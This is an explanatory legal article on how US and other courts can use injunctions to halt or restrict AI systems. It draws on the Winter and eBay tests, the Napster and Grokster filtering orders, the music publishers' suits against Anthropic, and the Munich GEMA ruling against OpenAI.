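# Court-Ordered Injunctions as a Way to Halt or Restrict AI Systems

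## What an injunction is and what a court must find to grant one

An injunction is a court order that requires a party to do something or to stop doing it, with penalties for disobedience. It governs future conduct, unlike damages, which most civil lawsuits seek and which compensate for harm already done. American judges have issued injunctions against polluters, patent infringers, striking unions and the government. Since 2000, plaintiffs have sought them against digital products and, more recently, against AI systems.

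In September 2026 James Uthmeier, the attorney general of Florida, asked a judge for an unusually broad injunction. It would stop OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from building new AI models without independent guardrails, and would keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). Florida had sued the company in June under the state's consumer-protection statute. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to warn Floridians of the product's dangers, misrepresented its safety and created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026).

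A judge who found an AI system alarming would still have to apply a legal test before granting an injunction, and the tests come from disputes over naval sonar, an auction website's infringement of a patent and a hazardous waste dump. The tests are old because injunctions are an old remedy. In the English system that American courts inherited, courts of law awarded money, while a separate court of equity could order someone to do or stop doing something, at its discretion and only where money would not be an adequate remedy. The two kinds of court have long since merged, but a judge may still refuse an injunction to a plaintiff with a good claim, and normally will if damages would be adequate.

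### The kinds of order and how long each lasts

The fastest kind is the temporary restraining order (TRO), which a judge can grant on the day of the request, sometimes before hearing from the other side. Federal courts follow Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen et al., 2026). To get a TRO without notice, the applicant must swear to specific facts showing immediate and irreparable injury before the opponent can be heard, and its lawyer must certify any efforts to give notice, or why notice should not be required. Such an order expires within 14 days. The judge can extend it once for a similar period for good cause, or for longer if the restrained party agrees. That party can ask the judge to dissolve the order on two days' notice or less.

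California's deadlines are slightly different. Under Section 527 of the California Code of Civil Procedure (2019), a judge who grants a TRO without notice must set a hearing within 15 days, or within 22 for good cause. The defendant may postpone the hearing once, ordinarily by at least 15 days, to prepare its response. The TRO stays in force during the postponement, so it can last more than a month.

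A preliminary injunction lasts until the court decides the case. Florida calls it a temporary injunction, which is what Uthmeier requested. Federal and California courts may not grant one without notice to the other side, and the judge usually hears evidence first, which takes time. In the California Supreme Court's *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the hazardous waste case, the trial judge held hearings on nine days over three months. A Florida judge held hearings for thirteen days before granting the order at issue in the Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal's *E-Racer Tech, LLC v. Office of the Attorney General* (2016).

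A preliminary injunction can also last for years. The waste order had been in place since August 1981 when the California Supreme Court upheld it in November 1983, and the case had still not gone to trial. For a company whose products go out of date within a year, an order that long could settle the dispute in practice, whoever eventually won. Federal judges can shorten the wait under Rule 65 by bringing the trial forward and merging it with the preliminary hearing.

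A court grants a permanent injunction after the plaintiff has won. It does not expire automatically, but either side can ask the court to change it if the facts or the law change. A consent order has the same force, but the parties write the terms and a judge or agency approves them. It lasts as long as those terms provide, and the defendant may agree to duties that no court would have imposed after a trial.

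### The four factors

The federal test for a preliminary injunction comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). Environmental groups had sued the Navy over sonar training off southern California. They argued that sonar injured whales and dolphins and that the Navy had to prepare a full environmental impact statement first. The Court held that a plaintiff in that position must establish four things:

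1. It will probably win the case, which lawyers call likelihood of success on the merits.
2. It will probably suffer irreparable harm, that is, harm that money paid later could not make good, if the court waits.
3. The balance of equities favors it: what it stands to lose without the order outweighs what the defendant stands to lose with it.
4. The order would serve the public interest.

The parties disputed the second item. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm when the plaintiff had a strong case. The Supreme Court called that too lenient for "an extraordinary remedy never awarded as of right" and required plaintiffs to show that irreparable harm is likely.

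But the Navy won on the last two factors. The Court declined to decide whether the environmental groups had the better legal argument, and reasoned that even if irreparable harm was likely, the need to train crews against quiet submarines plainly outweighed it. It relied on declarations from senior officers and on the deference that judges give to military judgment. An AI company could not itself claim that deference, although a government declaration that its models mattered to national defense would bring its case closer to the Navy's.

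In the same decision, Chief Justice Roberts remarked that the Navy was not engaged in "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects." It had trained with sonar in those waters for 40 years and had published a 293-page assessment. A plaintiff suing over a new AI model could cite that remark and argue that the model does represent a new type of activity with unknown effects. But the remark does not relax the test, and a plaintiff who can say only that the effects are unknown has trouble proving that harm is likely.

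The Court also considered whether the order fit the legal claim. The groups claimed that the Navy had to write an impact statement. The Court said that even a complete victory on that claim would not justify a permanent ban on the training, because a judge could order the Navy to write the statement instead. The first order in the case had banned the sonar outright. The Ninth Circuit stayed that order and then held it overbroad, and the trial judge replaced it with six restrictions. The Navy challenged two of them, and the Supreme Court struck out both.

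The leading case on permanent injunctions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange, L.L.C.* (2006). MercExchange had proved that eBay infringed its patent, and the appeals court for patent cases had been granting permanent injunctions almost automatically once a plaintiff proved infringement. The Supreme Court unanimously ended that practice. It held that a winning plaintiff must show that it has suffered irreparable injury, that damages and other legal remedies are inadequate, that the balance of hardships warrants an order, and that an injunction would not disserve the public interest. Proof that the defendant broke the law therefore does not by itself entitle a plaintiff to an order stopping the conduct, and the defendant may have to pay damages instead.

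How strictly judges must apply the *Winter* factors is still disputed. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, defended a sliding scale on which a very strong legal case can make up for less certain harm. Morath observes in *A Mild Winter* that the majority endorsed a four-factor test without explaining how to apply it. The Ninth Circuit used that latitude in *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011). It held that a plaintiff who raises "serious questions" on the merits, without showing that it will probably win, can still get a preliminary injunction if the hardships tip sharply in its favor and it also shows likely irreparable harm and a public interest in the order. This version of the test matters for AI because several of the largest developers have their headquarters in the Ninth Circuit. It is most useful when the evidence of harm is strong and the law is unsettled, as it is for most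 claims about AI, but it doesn't help a plaintiff with a strong legal case and weak evidence of harm.

### When the plaintiff is a government

Governments often argue that they should not have to prove harm case by case, because the legislature has already decided that the conduct is harmful. The Supreme Court largely rejected that argument for federal agencies in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024). Employees at a Tennessee Starbucks had invited a television crew into the store after hours to promote their union drive, and the company fired several of them. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that polices unfair labor practices, sought an injunction. Some appeals courts had been applying a "less exacting" two-factor test to the Board's requests, according to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Holds That Traditional, Four-Part Preliminary Injunction Standard Applies* (2024).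 The Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 against using that test. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Lower Standard For Preliminary Injunctions* (2024) quotes Justice Thomas's reasoning that courts presume the four traditional criteria govern, and that nothing in the labor statute's text overcame the presumption. Congress can still write a lower standard for an agency, but it must do so clearly.

The requirements differ for state-law claims in state courts, which is one reason state attorneys general are such important plaintiffs in suits over AI. In Florida, a private party must ordinarily prove irreparable harm, a clear legal right to the order, the lack of an adequate remedy in damages, and a public interest (*Storer Communications, Inc. v. State, Dept. of Legal Affairs*, 1991). The attorney general does not have to prove three of these four when suing under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade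 Practices Act, because that act expressly authorizes the state to seek injunctions. The Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal confirmed in *E-Racer* that the state needs to show only a substantial likelihood of success on the merits.

These orders can be severe. E-Racer ran a call center that sold technical support to people who called because false virus warnings had frightened them. The trial judge barred it from marketing its services, taking on new work and collecting payments for remote support, and made it deposit $500,000 for refunds. The appeals court upheld the whole order. Three years later, a trial judge lifted an injunction against a sham foreclosure-relief firm because the state had not pleaded actual damages, and the same appeals court restored it in *Office of the Attorney General v. Joseph James Bilotti, Jr.* (2019). The judges wrote that the state's "sole burden" was to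 show likelihood of success, whether or not anyone had yet been harmed.

To succeed on the merits there, however, the state had to show a practice likely to deceive a consumer who acts reasonably. Such evidence naturally supports an order about what a company tells its customers, but a state that wants to stop the engineering behind the product needs a longer argument. Florida's complaint against OpenAI does allege "irreparable injury to the public," as quoted in the Florida Phoenix article *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026).

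California starts from two factors: how likely the plaintiff is to win, and how the harm to it without an order compares with the harm to the defendant with one. In *IT Corp.* the county of Imperial had given a company a permit for a waste site at a place called Superstition Hills, and then accused it of accepting wastes that the permit did not cover. The county argued that it did not need to prove harm at all. The company wanted a full weighing of hardships. The California Supreme Court gave each side part of what it asked for, in a sequence of steps:

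- A government that sues under a law which specifically provides for injunctions must show a reasonable probability that it will win.
- If it does, the court presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.
- The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm.
- Only then does the court compare the actual harms, together with how certain the outcome looks. Neither consideration automatically prevails.

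The waste company failed at the third step. It would lose substantial revenue, but it could still accept the wastes its permit allowed, and the court did not consider the loss grave. In California, a narrow order is therefore easier for a government to justify, and it gives the defendant less chance of rebutting the presumption and forcing the court to compare the harms to each side.

State and city lawyers used this test in 2020, when they sued the technology companies Uber and Lyft for treating drivers as independent contractors. They relied on a new labor statute and on the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), California's general law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They moved for a preliminary injunction on 25 June, and the court granted it on 10 August. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order on People's Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Related Motions*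 (2020), the judge accepted that the companies would have to restructure their businesses, but treated this as a consequence of obeying a law they should have prepared for. He added that California has its own sliding scale, which lets the state show less harm when its legal case is very strong. On appeal, the companies argued that the presumption should apply only to orders that forbid something, not to those that compel a business to change. The appeals court disagreed, though it scrutinizes orders compelling change more closely, as Severson & Werson noted.

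The judge thought the state's likelihood of success "overwhelming" because the statute was clear and drivers so obviously did the companies' ordinary work. Most allegations against AI developers are not yet covered by a comparably clear rule. The presumption also applies only to governments. A nonprofit or a family that sues under the UCL faces the ordinary two-factor test, and judges count delay against private plaintiffs. When a group asked for an emergency order over messages that Uber was showing to its drivers, the San Francisco Superior Court refused, noting that the campaign had begun in August and the plaintiffs had not explained why they waited months to sue.

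### What an order must contain and whom it binds

Rule 65 adds conditions that apply even after a plaintiff has met the four factors. The first is that the plaintiff must post security, in an amount the judge considers proper, to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to have been wrongful. The federal government is exempt, as is the state of California in its own courts. The requirement could be decisive for a nonprofit, which could not come close to affording a bond that fully covered a stalled training run at a large AI company. The injunction would then depend on the judge's willingness to set a token amount.

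The order must also state its terms specifically and describe the forbidden or required acts in reasonable detail, without referring to the complaint or another document. Fairness requires this because people can go to jail for disobeying. An order against building "unsafe" models would be too vague, but one barring a company from offering a named feature to accounts registered to minors would probably be specific enough. E-Racer relied on a similar requirement in Florida, arguing that the order against it called for a monitor without specifying the monitor's identity or duties. The appeals court answered that the company could tell without guessing what it was forbidden to do, and could ask the trial judge about the rest.

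Finally, Rule 65 limits who must obey an injunction. The order binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and other people "in active concert or participation" with them, but each only after receiving actual notice of it. It would bind a contractor that knowingly finished a forbidden training run on the company's behalf. It would not bind a rival that trained a similar model on its own, and it usually would not bind a stranger who had lawfully downloaded a copy of the model before the order.

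### Appeal, stay and contempt

A defendant in federal court can appeal a preliminary injunction without waiting for the trial. Appellate judges defer to the trial judge on the facts and on the weighing of harms, but not on questions of law. The defendant must obey the order during the appeal, even if it thinks the order is plainly wrong, unless a court pauses the order by granting a stay. Trial judges sometimes grant a short stay themselves. The judge in the Uber case gave the companies ten days to seek review, and the appeals court then kept his order on hold while it heard the case. It affirmed the order in October 2020. Twelve days later California's voters passed Proposition 22, which exempted the companies from the labor statute, and the California Court of Appeal's *Order Modifying Opinion; and Order Denying Petitions for Rehearing* (2020) left the companies to ask the trial judge to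 lift the injunction. A party that disobeys an order in force commits contempt. Judges usually respond with fines that grow until the party complies, and they can also jail individuals, including company officers who defy an order that binds them.

### People who did not sue

Until 2025, federal trial judges sometimes issued universal injunctions, which barred the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people outside the case. The Supreme Court ended the practice by 6 to 3 in *Trump v. CASA*, a dispute over an executive order on birthright citizenship. The Court held that such orders likely exceed the powers that Congress gave federal courts in 1789. A judge may give each plaintiff complete relief but no more. Weil's *Supreme Court Ends Universal Injunctions* (2025) identifies the two remaining ways to get a broad order: a class action, in which a few plaintiffs formally represent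 many, and a case in which the named plaintiff cannot get complete relief any other way.

That second route may leave room for broad orders. Justice Barrett gave the example of a neighbor who plays loud music all night. If one household sues, the only practical remedy is to make him turn it down, which benefits the whole street. Stanford Law School's *Trump v. CASA and the Future of the Universal Injunction* argues that how courts read "complete relief" will determine how much universal relief persists in practice. An order against developing a model is similar to the music order, because nobody can halt a training run for one plaintiff and continue it for everyone else. An order about a chatbot feature is different, because the company can switch the feature off account by account. *CASA* also interprets a federal statute about federal courts, so it doesn't restrict state courts. California's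 Section 527 even allows a preliminary order in a class action before the judge has certified the class.

### A worked example

Wren is an invented chatbot with 20 million American users. Its "companion mode" remembers a user's troubles and sends unprompted messages at any hour. Three families sue the company in federal court, alleging that companion mode is defectively designed and drew their children, aged 13 to 15, into self-harm. They file medical records, a psychiatrist's sworn statement and an internal company study in which distressed teenagers who used the mode turned to adults for help less often. At first they ask only for an order that switches off companion mode for accounts that Wren's age-estimation system marks as under 18.

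The families' evidence concerns this feature and this age group, so it fits the claim they have to prove. If the judge has doubts about the law, they may still satisfy the first factor under the Ninth Circuit's "serious questions" standard. Injury to a child is clearly harm that money cannot repair. However, the families must show that *their* children are likely to be injured, and if they have already deleted the accounts, the company will argue that those children are no longer in danger. On the balance of hardships, the company would lose some customers' use of one feature. The public interest favors protecting children, though the interests of teenagers who find the feature helpful and adults whom the system mistakes for minors weigh against an order. The families have a good chance of getting an order, but after *CASA* it might cover only three accounts unless they sue as a class.

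Now suppose the families ask the judge to shut Wren down altogether. They have little evidence that the rest of the product, which people use for homework and office work, is defective. The judge would also have to ask how much irreparable harm would remain once companion mode was off for minors. The Supreme Court faulted the trial judge in *Winter* for not asking a very similar question, how much danger to whales remained under the restrictions the Navy had already accepted. The company would lose all its revenue from the product, and 20 million people would lose a service that nearly all of them use without injury. The company would also object that a shutdown silences speech in advance, which US courts call a prior restraint and presume unconstitutional. The families would very probably lose this request or get only the narrower order they could have asked for originally.

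If California's attorney general brought the same case in state court under the UCL, the three-account problem would disappear, and the court would presume public harm if the state showed a reasonable probability of winning. Like the waste company, the company would struggle to rebut that presumption if the order covered only companion mode, because most of its business would continue. If the order required a shutdown, the company could easily show grave harm, and the judge would then have to weigh the actual harm to both sides.

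## Napster: a copyright order that closed a service

Record companies and music publishers sued the music-sharing service Napster in 1999, and by July 2001 it was offline, without a trial. The plaintiffs had advantages that few people suing an AI company share: they owned most of what Napster's users were copying, copyright law clearly covered the copying, and they could count the copies.

### The first order never took effect

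Napster's free program sent the names of the MP3 files on each user's computer to Napster's servers, which kept a searchable index of logged-on users' files but stored no music. When a user chose a song, the server supplied the address of a computer that had it, and the user's computer copied the file directly from that computer, as the Ninth Circuit's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001) explains.

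On 26 July 2000, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal trial court for northern California granted a preliminary injunction against Napster. InternetNews' *Court Nixes Napster* reports that she ruled after a two-hour hearing and gave the company until midnight that Friday to comply. The order barred Napster from copying the plaintiffs' music, or helping others copy it, without permission. Patel found that as much as 87% of the files on the service might be copyrighted and that more than 70% might belong to the plaintiffs or be under their management. A survey suggested that college students were buying fewer CDs. Napster warned that an injunction could destroy it, but Patel called that harm "speculative" compared with the copying, which Napster admitted ran to as many as 10,000 files a second. She also applied an easier test than a judge would today, because *Winter* was not decided until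 eight years later.

On 28 July, hours before the deadline, the Ninth Circuit stayed the order, finding that Napster had raised "substantial questions of first impression", which no court had yet decided, about both the merits and the form of the injunction (order quoted in IT World Canada). The judges put the appeal on a fast schedule and heard argument on 2 October (Cabrera Blázquez, *Napster Continues Online*, 2000). They ruled on 12 February 2001 but kept the stay in place until Patel had rewritten her order. Patel had heard the request in two hours, but her first injunction never bound Napster, and more than 20 million people could keep using the service for another seven months.

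The appeals court agreed that an injunction was "not only warranted but required". Its objection was that Patel had made Napster alone responsible for keeping every one of the plaintiffs' songs off the system. The plaintiffs had two legal theories, and neither went that far:

- Contributory infringement means knowingly helping other people to infringe. The court held that an operator is not liable merely because people can use its network to infringe. It must know of specific infringing material and fail to remove it.
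- Vicarious infringement means profiting from infringement that one has the right and ability to stop. This did oblige Napster to police its system, but only as far as the design allowed, and Napster could read the names of files but not their contents.

Napster also argued that the order restricted its speech and that of its users. The judges rejected this argument because the copying was probably not fair use, the copyright exception that protects free expression, and a court may forbid copying that falls outside that exception. An AI company that objected to a copyright order as a prior restraint would face the same answer, but this reasoning does not apply to orders about dangerous or misleading output. Napster also offered to pay royalties in place of an injunction. The court refused because that would force the copyright owners to do business with a company that had profited from infringing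 their rights.

The bond ruling may matter more to anyone planning to sue an AI developer. Patel had set the bond at $5 million. Napster said it was worth between $1.5 billion and $2 billion, so the bond covered at most about a third of one percent of its value. The appeals court left the amount unchanged.

### How the modified order divided the work

Patel issued the new injunction on 5 March 2001, in nearly identical versions for the several suits against Napster. The version in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Metallica v. Napster, Inc* (2001), which covered the cases brought by the band Metallica and the rapper Dr. Dre, set up this procedure:

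1. The rights holder lists each work by title and artist or composer, names at least one file on Napster that contains it, and certifies that it owns or controls the rights.
2. Napster has three business days to keep such files out of its index. It must also check the name of every file that users offer as they log on, before the name enters the index.
3. Both sides look for misspellings and other variants.
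4. Rights holders may list a forthcoming recording if people are very likely to copy it, and Napster must then block it from the first file.

Listing a song once therefore covered every copy of it, whatever the file was called. Patel explained that an order covering only the files the plaintiffs had found would be "illusory", because a file left the index whenever its owner logged off and another user could offer the same song under a new name. She allowed Napster to ask for a hearing if it disputed that its system could do what the order required, but it had to obey in the meantime.

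The first filter checked file names against a list of banned artist and title pairs. Napster put the list at about 26,000 pairs in its March compliance report. In a later report, Napster (2001) told the court that the number of files per user had fallen by more than half in under three weeks. But users could defeat the filter by misspelling a name. On 10 April Patel called the situation "disgraceful". She reasoned that if users could find a song, Napster could block it, and that otherwise "maybe the system needs to be closed down", according to the music trade site Hits Daily Double.

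### Why more than 99% was not enough

Napster then built a better filter using audio fingerprinting, which identifies a recording from its sound, so renaming a file no longer got it past the filter. The company itself switched off file transfers on 2 July to install the filter, and they were still off when its lawyers met Patel on 11 July, as Harris reported in *Judge orders Napster off-line* (2001). The lawyers told her that the filter could block more than 99% of infringing files and that Napster was ready to restart. Patel ordered Napster to keep transfers off, saying that the standard was "to get it down to zero."

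Stereophile's *Last Gasp for Napster?* reports that the filter blocked 99.4%, presumably of the listed songs. It also reports that music industry monitors had found 174 copyrighted titles among 950,000 files, presumably those still on offer, an error rate of about 0.02%. Napster's lawyer said that no system run by humans would reach zero. The record companies' lawyer replied that even one unblocked song could reach millions of people, which was a fair point because anyone who downloads a song through file sharing can offer it to others.

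The shutdown order was in force for only a week. On 18 July the Ninth Circuit stayed it with a two-sentence order, according to Pollstar's *Napster Can Go Back Online*. Napster could have restarted the free service but did not. It still had to obey the March injunction and was preparing a paid service, and it eventually sold its name and a few other assets to another company, as Techdirt's *The Aftermath Of Napster* (2013) recounts. The whole sequence of orders, rather than the July order alone, seems to have closed Napster.

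The Ninth Circuit upheld both the March injunction and the shutdown order on 25 March 2002, in an opinion FindLaw reproduces as *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc*. The court interpreted "zero" less strictly than Patel's words suggest. The standard applied only to works the plaintiffs had properly listed, and for those Napster had to "do everything feasible". But the filter still missed some listed works, and Patel had found that Napster could improve it, which was enough to justify keeping the service off. The court also held that she could require a new kind of filter once the old one had failed, even while Napster was appealing.

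The difference between "zero" and "everything feasible" would matter greatly to the developer of a hosted model. Suppose a court orders a chatbot company to stop reproducing a list of song lyrics. Users try to extract them a million times a day, and the company's filter catches 99.4% of the attempts, so 6,000 get through daily. (Anthropic has agreed with music publishers to keep filters of this kind.) Under a standard of literally zero, the chatbot probably stays offline permanently, because users keep finding new wordings that a filter misses. Under "everything feasible", the company can operate once it shows that no available filter does better, though it may have to stay offline while it proves that.

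The chatbot company could fairly argue that each failure gives one lyric to one user, whereas an unblocked song on Napster was available to everyone. But it could not cite the limits of its system, as Napster did, because it can inspect every prompt and answer. Specifying what to block would be harder for dangerous advice than for songs, because a publisher can list song titles but nobody can list every form that dangerous advice might take. A judge asked to order a filter against such advice would first need a definition precise enough for Rule 65.

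### The successors had no index to switch off

Patel's orders could work because every search passed through one company's servers. The songs stayed on users' hard drives, but people could not find them without the index on those servers. Stereophile mentions reports that as many as 150,000 people stayed logged on after transfers had stopped.

Other users moved to programs such as LimeWire, KaZaA and BitTorrent, which Logie's *Peers, Pirates, and Persuasion* calls the second wave of file-sharing programs. StreamCast Networks had sought Napster's users directly, promoting its program Morpheus as the next Napster while the original was in legal danger, and its revenue rose sharply. Morpheus came to run on Gnutella, an open network that StreamCast did not own. In 2003 the trial judge, Stephen Wilson, found that if StreamCast shut down and turned off every computer it controlled, users would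 continue sharing files with little or no interruption.

Film studios and record companies had sued StreamCast and a similar company, Grokster, in 2001. The plaintiffs lost at first because the software also had lawful uses. In 2005 the US Supreme Court held that the companies could still be liable for inducing their users to infringe (summarized in The Register, 2007). The other defendants settled (Los Angeles Times, *The beat(down) goes on*, 2007), and the group behind Kazaa accepted a consent judgment with a permanent injunction. StreamCast did not settle, and it lost on liability in September 2006. A court decided to grant an injunction against it in October 2007, six years after the suit began.

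In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd*, Wilson (2007) applied the four factors from *eBay* and refused to presume irreparable harm from infringement alone. He found irreparable harm because StreamCast could almost certainly never pay the damages it would owe, and because songs copied through Morpheus would go on being copied elsewhere, where the plaintiffs could not recover from StreamCast. The first ground would be harder to establish against a large AI developer, which would have far more money.

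The plaintiffs wanted Morpheus off the market until StreamCast could "exhaustively" prevent infringement. Wilson refused because no filter could do that, so the order would have amounted to a ban, and copyright owners ordinarily cannot decide whether a product with lawful uses may exist. He also doubted that a shutdown would stop much copying, since the old software would keep running and StreamCast would no longer be there to offer a filtered version. He decided instead to require "the most effective means available" to reduce infringement while preserving lawful uses as far as feasible. As in Napster's case, the plaintiffs would have to list their works first. A court-appointed expert would help choose the filter, cost would carry little weight, and the standard could rise as the technology improved.

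This is close to the "everything feasible" that the Ninth Circuit had asked of Napster. In practice, though, while their filters were still imperfect, Napster had to keep its transfers off but StreamCast could keep distributing Morpheus.

A filter achieves little when most people are running an older version of the software, as StreamCast's own figures show. StreamCast began distributing filtered software in November 2006 and claimed that by mid-January the filter blocked 92.5% of copyrighted audio and video files. But only about a third of download sessions in December and January used the filtered version. If infringing downloads were spread evenly across versions, the filter was stopping roughly 31% of them. The plaintiffs presented evidence that in December users could still download every song in the Billboard Top 40. StreamCast had copied its list of artists from an industry website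 that named only those with gold or platinum records.

StreamCast could urge people to upgrade but could not force them to. An earlier post on Freedom to Tinker, the blog that published *Grokster Case Lumbers On; Judge To Issue Permanent Injunction*, explains why. A user can write-protect the program's files, restore an old copy after an update or block the program's connections with a firewall. The plaintiffs did not ask for forced upgrades. They proposed pop-up messages irritating enough to drive people off the old versions, and a ban on selling advertising in those versions. Judge Wilson declined to impose the advertising ban, which he thought would not reduce infringement, but kept it available as a penalty if StreamCast disobeyed.

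In a footnote, Wilson considered the possibility that a future company might deliberately design its product so that nobody could filter it. A complete ban on distribution might then be the only order that would work, but he was not sure that copyright law would allow one. Even a ban would reach only the company's future copies, and people who already had the program could keep passing it on, as they did with DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs.

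## Copyright and trademark orders against AI developers

The orders against Napster and StreamCast controlled what people could get from a service. Music publishers have asked courts for similar orders against AI developers, and for orders controlling which works go into a model. An American judge refused an order of the second kind in 2025, but a German court has since granted one for six named songs. American courts have acted faster on product names, and OpenAI has had to give up two.

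### Filters by agreement

Three groups of music publishers, Concord, Universal and ABKCO, sued Anthropic in October 2023. They alleged that the company had copied their lyrics to train its chatbot, Claude, and that Claude reproduced the lyrics on request. A month later they moved for a preliminary injunction. According to Tech Policy Press, they wanted Anthropic to "implement effective guardrails" to stop Claude from giving out the lyrics to 500 listed songs. They also wanted the company to stop making or using unauthorized copies of their lyrics to train future models.

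The publishers' motion took sixteen months to resolve. They had sued in Tennessee, where a judge decided in June 2024 that the court had no jurisdiction over Anthropic and sent the case to California without ruling on the motion. They refiled it in August, and Judge Eumi Lee of the federal court for northern California heard argument in November. While the motion was pending, Anthropic trained and released Claude 3 and several successors, the kind of future models the publishers had wanted to keep their lyrics out of.

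By the time of the second filing Anthropic had filters in place, and the publishers asked only that it keep them. The two sides agreed on terms, which Lee signed on 2 January 2025 as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025):

- Anthropic keeps its existing filters and applies consistent ones to new models and products. It may change them if the changes do not materially weaken them.
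- The publishers may give written notice that the filters are letting lyrics through. Anthropic must investigate and reply in detail, saying either how and when it will fix the problem or that it does not intend to.
- The publishers can ask the court to step in quickly, and the court can enforce the agreement "by all lawful and appropriate means."

Anthropic's agreement with the publishers requires only that its filters keep working as well as they already did, so Anthropic can comply without improving them. Napster, by contrast, had to do everything feasible to make its filter work. But the publishers got an enforceable promise that covers models Anthropic had not yet built, without having to prove anything. Universal said that Anthropic had "effectively" acknowledged the merits of the claims about output, although neither side admitted fault in the agreement.

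### Why the judge would not restrict training

Lee denied the rest of the motion on 25 March 2025, objecting first to its scope. The publishers control millions of songs and had not limited the training ban to the 500 in their complaint. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit* reports that the ban might have covered "hundreds of thousands" of songs, including some the publishers had yet to acquire. The publishers could not say how many songs it would cover, and Lee saw "no manageable process" for enforcing it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Beats Publishers' Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit* (2025). Anthropic had called compliance "virtually impossible" without a clearly defined library of lyrics, according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*.

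A list of songs would have answered much of this objection, and the publishers already had one with 500 songs. In *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, Li argues that vague legal terms, rather than technology, stand in the way of orders like this. Li has suggested "machine unlearning", a set of techniques that remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, as a possible remedy. But the publishers' motion would have failed even with a precise list, because Lee also found no irreparable harm.

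The publishers said that training on their lyrics damaged their reputations and weakened their position in selling licenses. Extracts from the order in Sookman (2025) show that their examples of reputational harm mostly concerned Claude's output, such as lyrics that appeared without the songwriter's name or mixed with other text. The filter agreement they obtained in January had already dealt with output, so they could no longer rely on much of this evidence in March. They also argued that they had lost control over their works. Lee answered that every infringement involves some loss of control, and that accepting the argument would make injunctions automatic in copyright cases.

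The publishers could not name a licensing deal they had lost or a license they had renegotiated on worse terms. Their own evidence showed that the market for AI training licenses had grown during the lawsuit. Lee reasoned that if other developers were paying for material, a court could later calculate what Anthropic owed.

Copyright owners who show that AI companies buy licenses also show that money could compensate them for the harm, but without that evidence they have trouble proving that there is a market to damage. The publishers' best answer was that unlicensed training would become "entrenched" in the industry before a trial and permanently weaken their bargaining position. That may well be right, but Lee found that their declarations gave no specifics.

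She also pointed out that no one had settled whether training on copyrighted text is fair use, and she declined to protect licensing rights that might not exist. She did not decide who would probably win.

### What has happened in the case since

The next day Lee dismissed the claims that Anthropic was liable for infringement by Claude's users. The publishers had not alleged that any actual user had obtained lyrics, and at least some of their examples came from their own investigators, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Loeb & Loeb reported later that year that the publishers' amended claims had survived.

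In March 2026 the publishers asked Lee to rule, without a trial, that Anthropic had infringed the copyrights in the lyrics to 499 songs. They argue that Anthropic trained Claude to answer requests for lyrics, and that machine-written lyrics dilute the market for human ones. She heard argument on 21 October and had not ruled three days later, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* describes her as open to Anthropic's defense, but at a later hearing she called its fair use arguments "slippery," according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. If the publishers win, they will still have to meet the *eBay* test before she can grant a permanent injunction, and her 2025 ruling suggests she will ask why damages are not enough.

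The same publishers filed a second suit in January 2026 over lyrics that they say Anthropic downloaded from pirate libraries. They want more than $3 billion, a permanent injunction and the destruction of all infringing copies (Music Business Worldwide; IPWatchdog, *Music Publishers File New Piracy Suit Against Anthropic Alleging Mass Torrenting*, 2026). In early November a judge dismissed claims covering more than 20,000 songs but let the publishers try again (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). Sony, Warner Chappell and BMG have brought similar suits, and the Sony and Warner complaint covers "tens of thousands" of compositions (Axios, *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property*, 2026).

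### A German court finds the lyrics inside the model

GEMA licenses music in Germany on behalf of songwriters and publishers. In November 2024 it sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics to nine German songs, and the Regional Court of Munich I ruled on 11 November 2025. The court reached a full judgment on the merits in less time than Lee took to rule on a preliminary motion.

GEMA showed that ChatGPT returned large parts of the lyrics word for word in answer to simple questions. According to Chambers and Partners, OpenAI replied that its models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, store no texts and reflect only statistical patterns from training. The court reasoned that texts of that length could not have come out by chance, so the models had to contain them in recoverable form. Copyright covers copies in any form, and on this view a set of numbers that reliably yields a lyric is a copy of it, even if nobody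 can read the words in it. The court also held that the German exception for text and data mining, which permits copying for analysis, does not cover keeping the works inside the model. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the English High Court had declined to treat an image model's weights as an infringing copy.

The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. OpenAI must also disclose information and pay damages, in an amount to be decided later. The court dismissed one of GEMA's claims, that attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights, as Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) notes.

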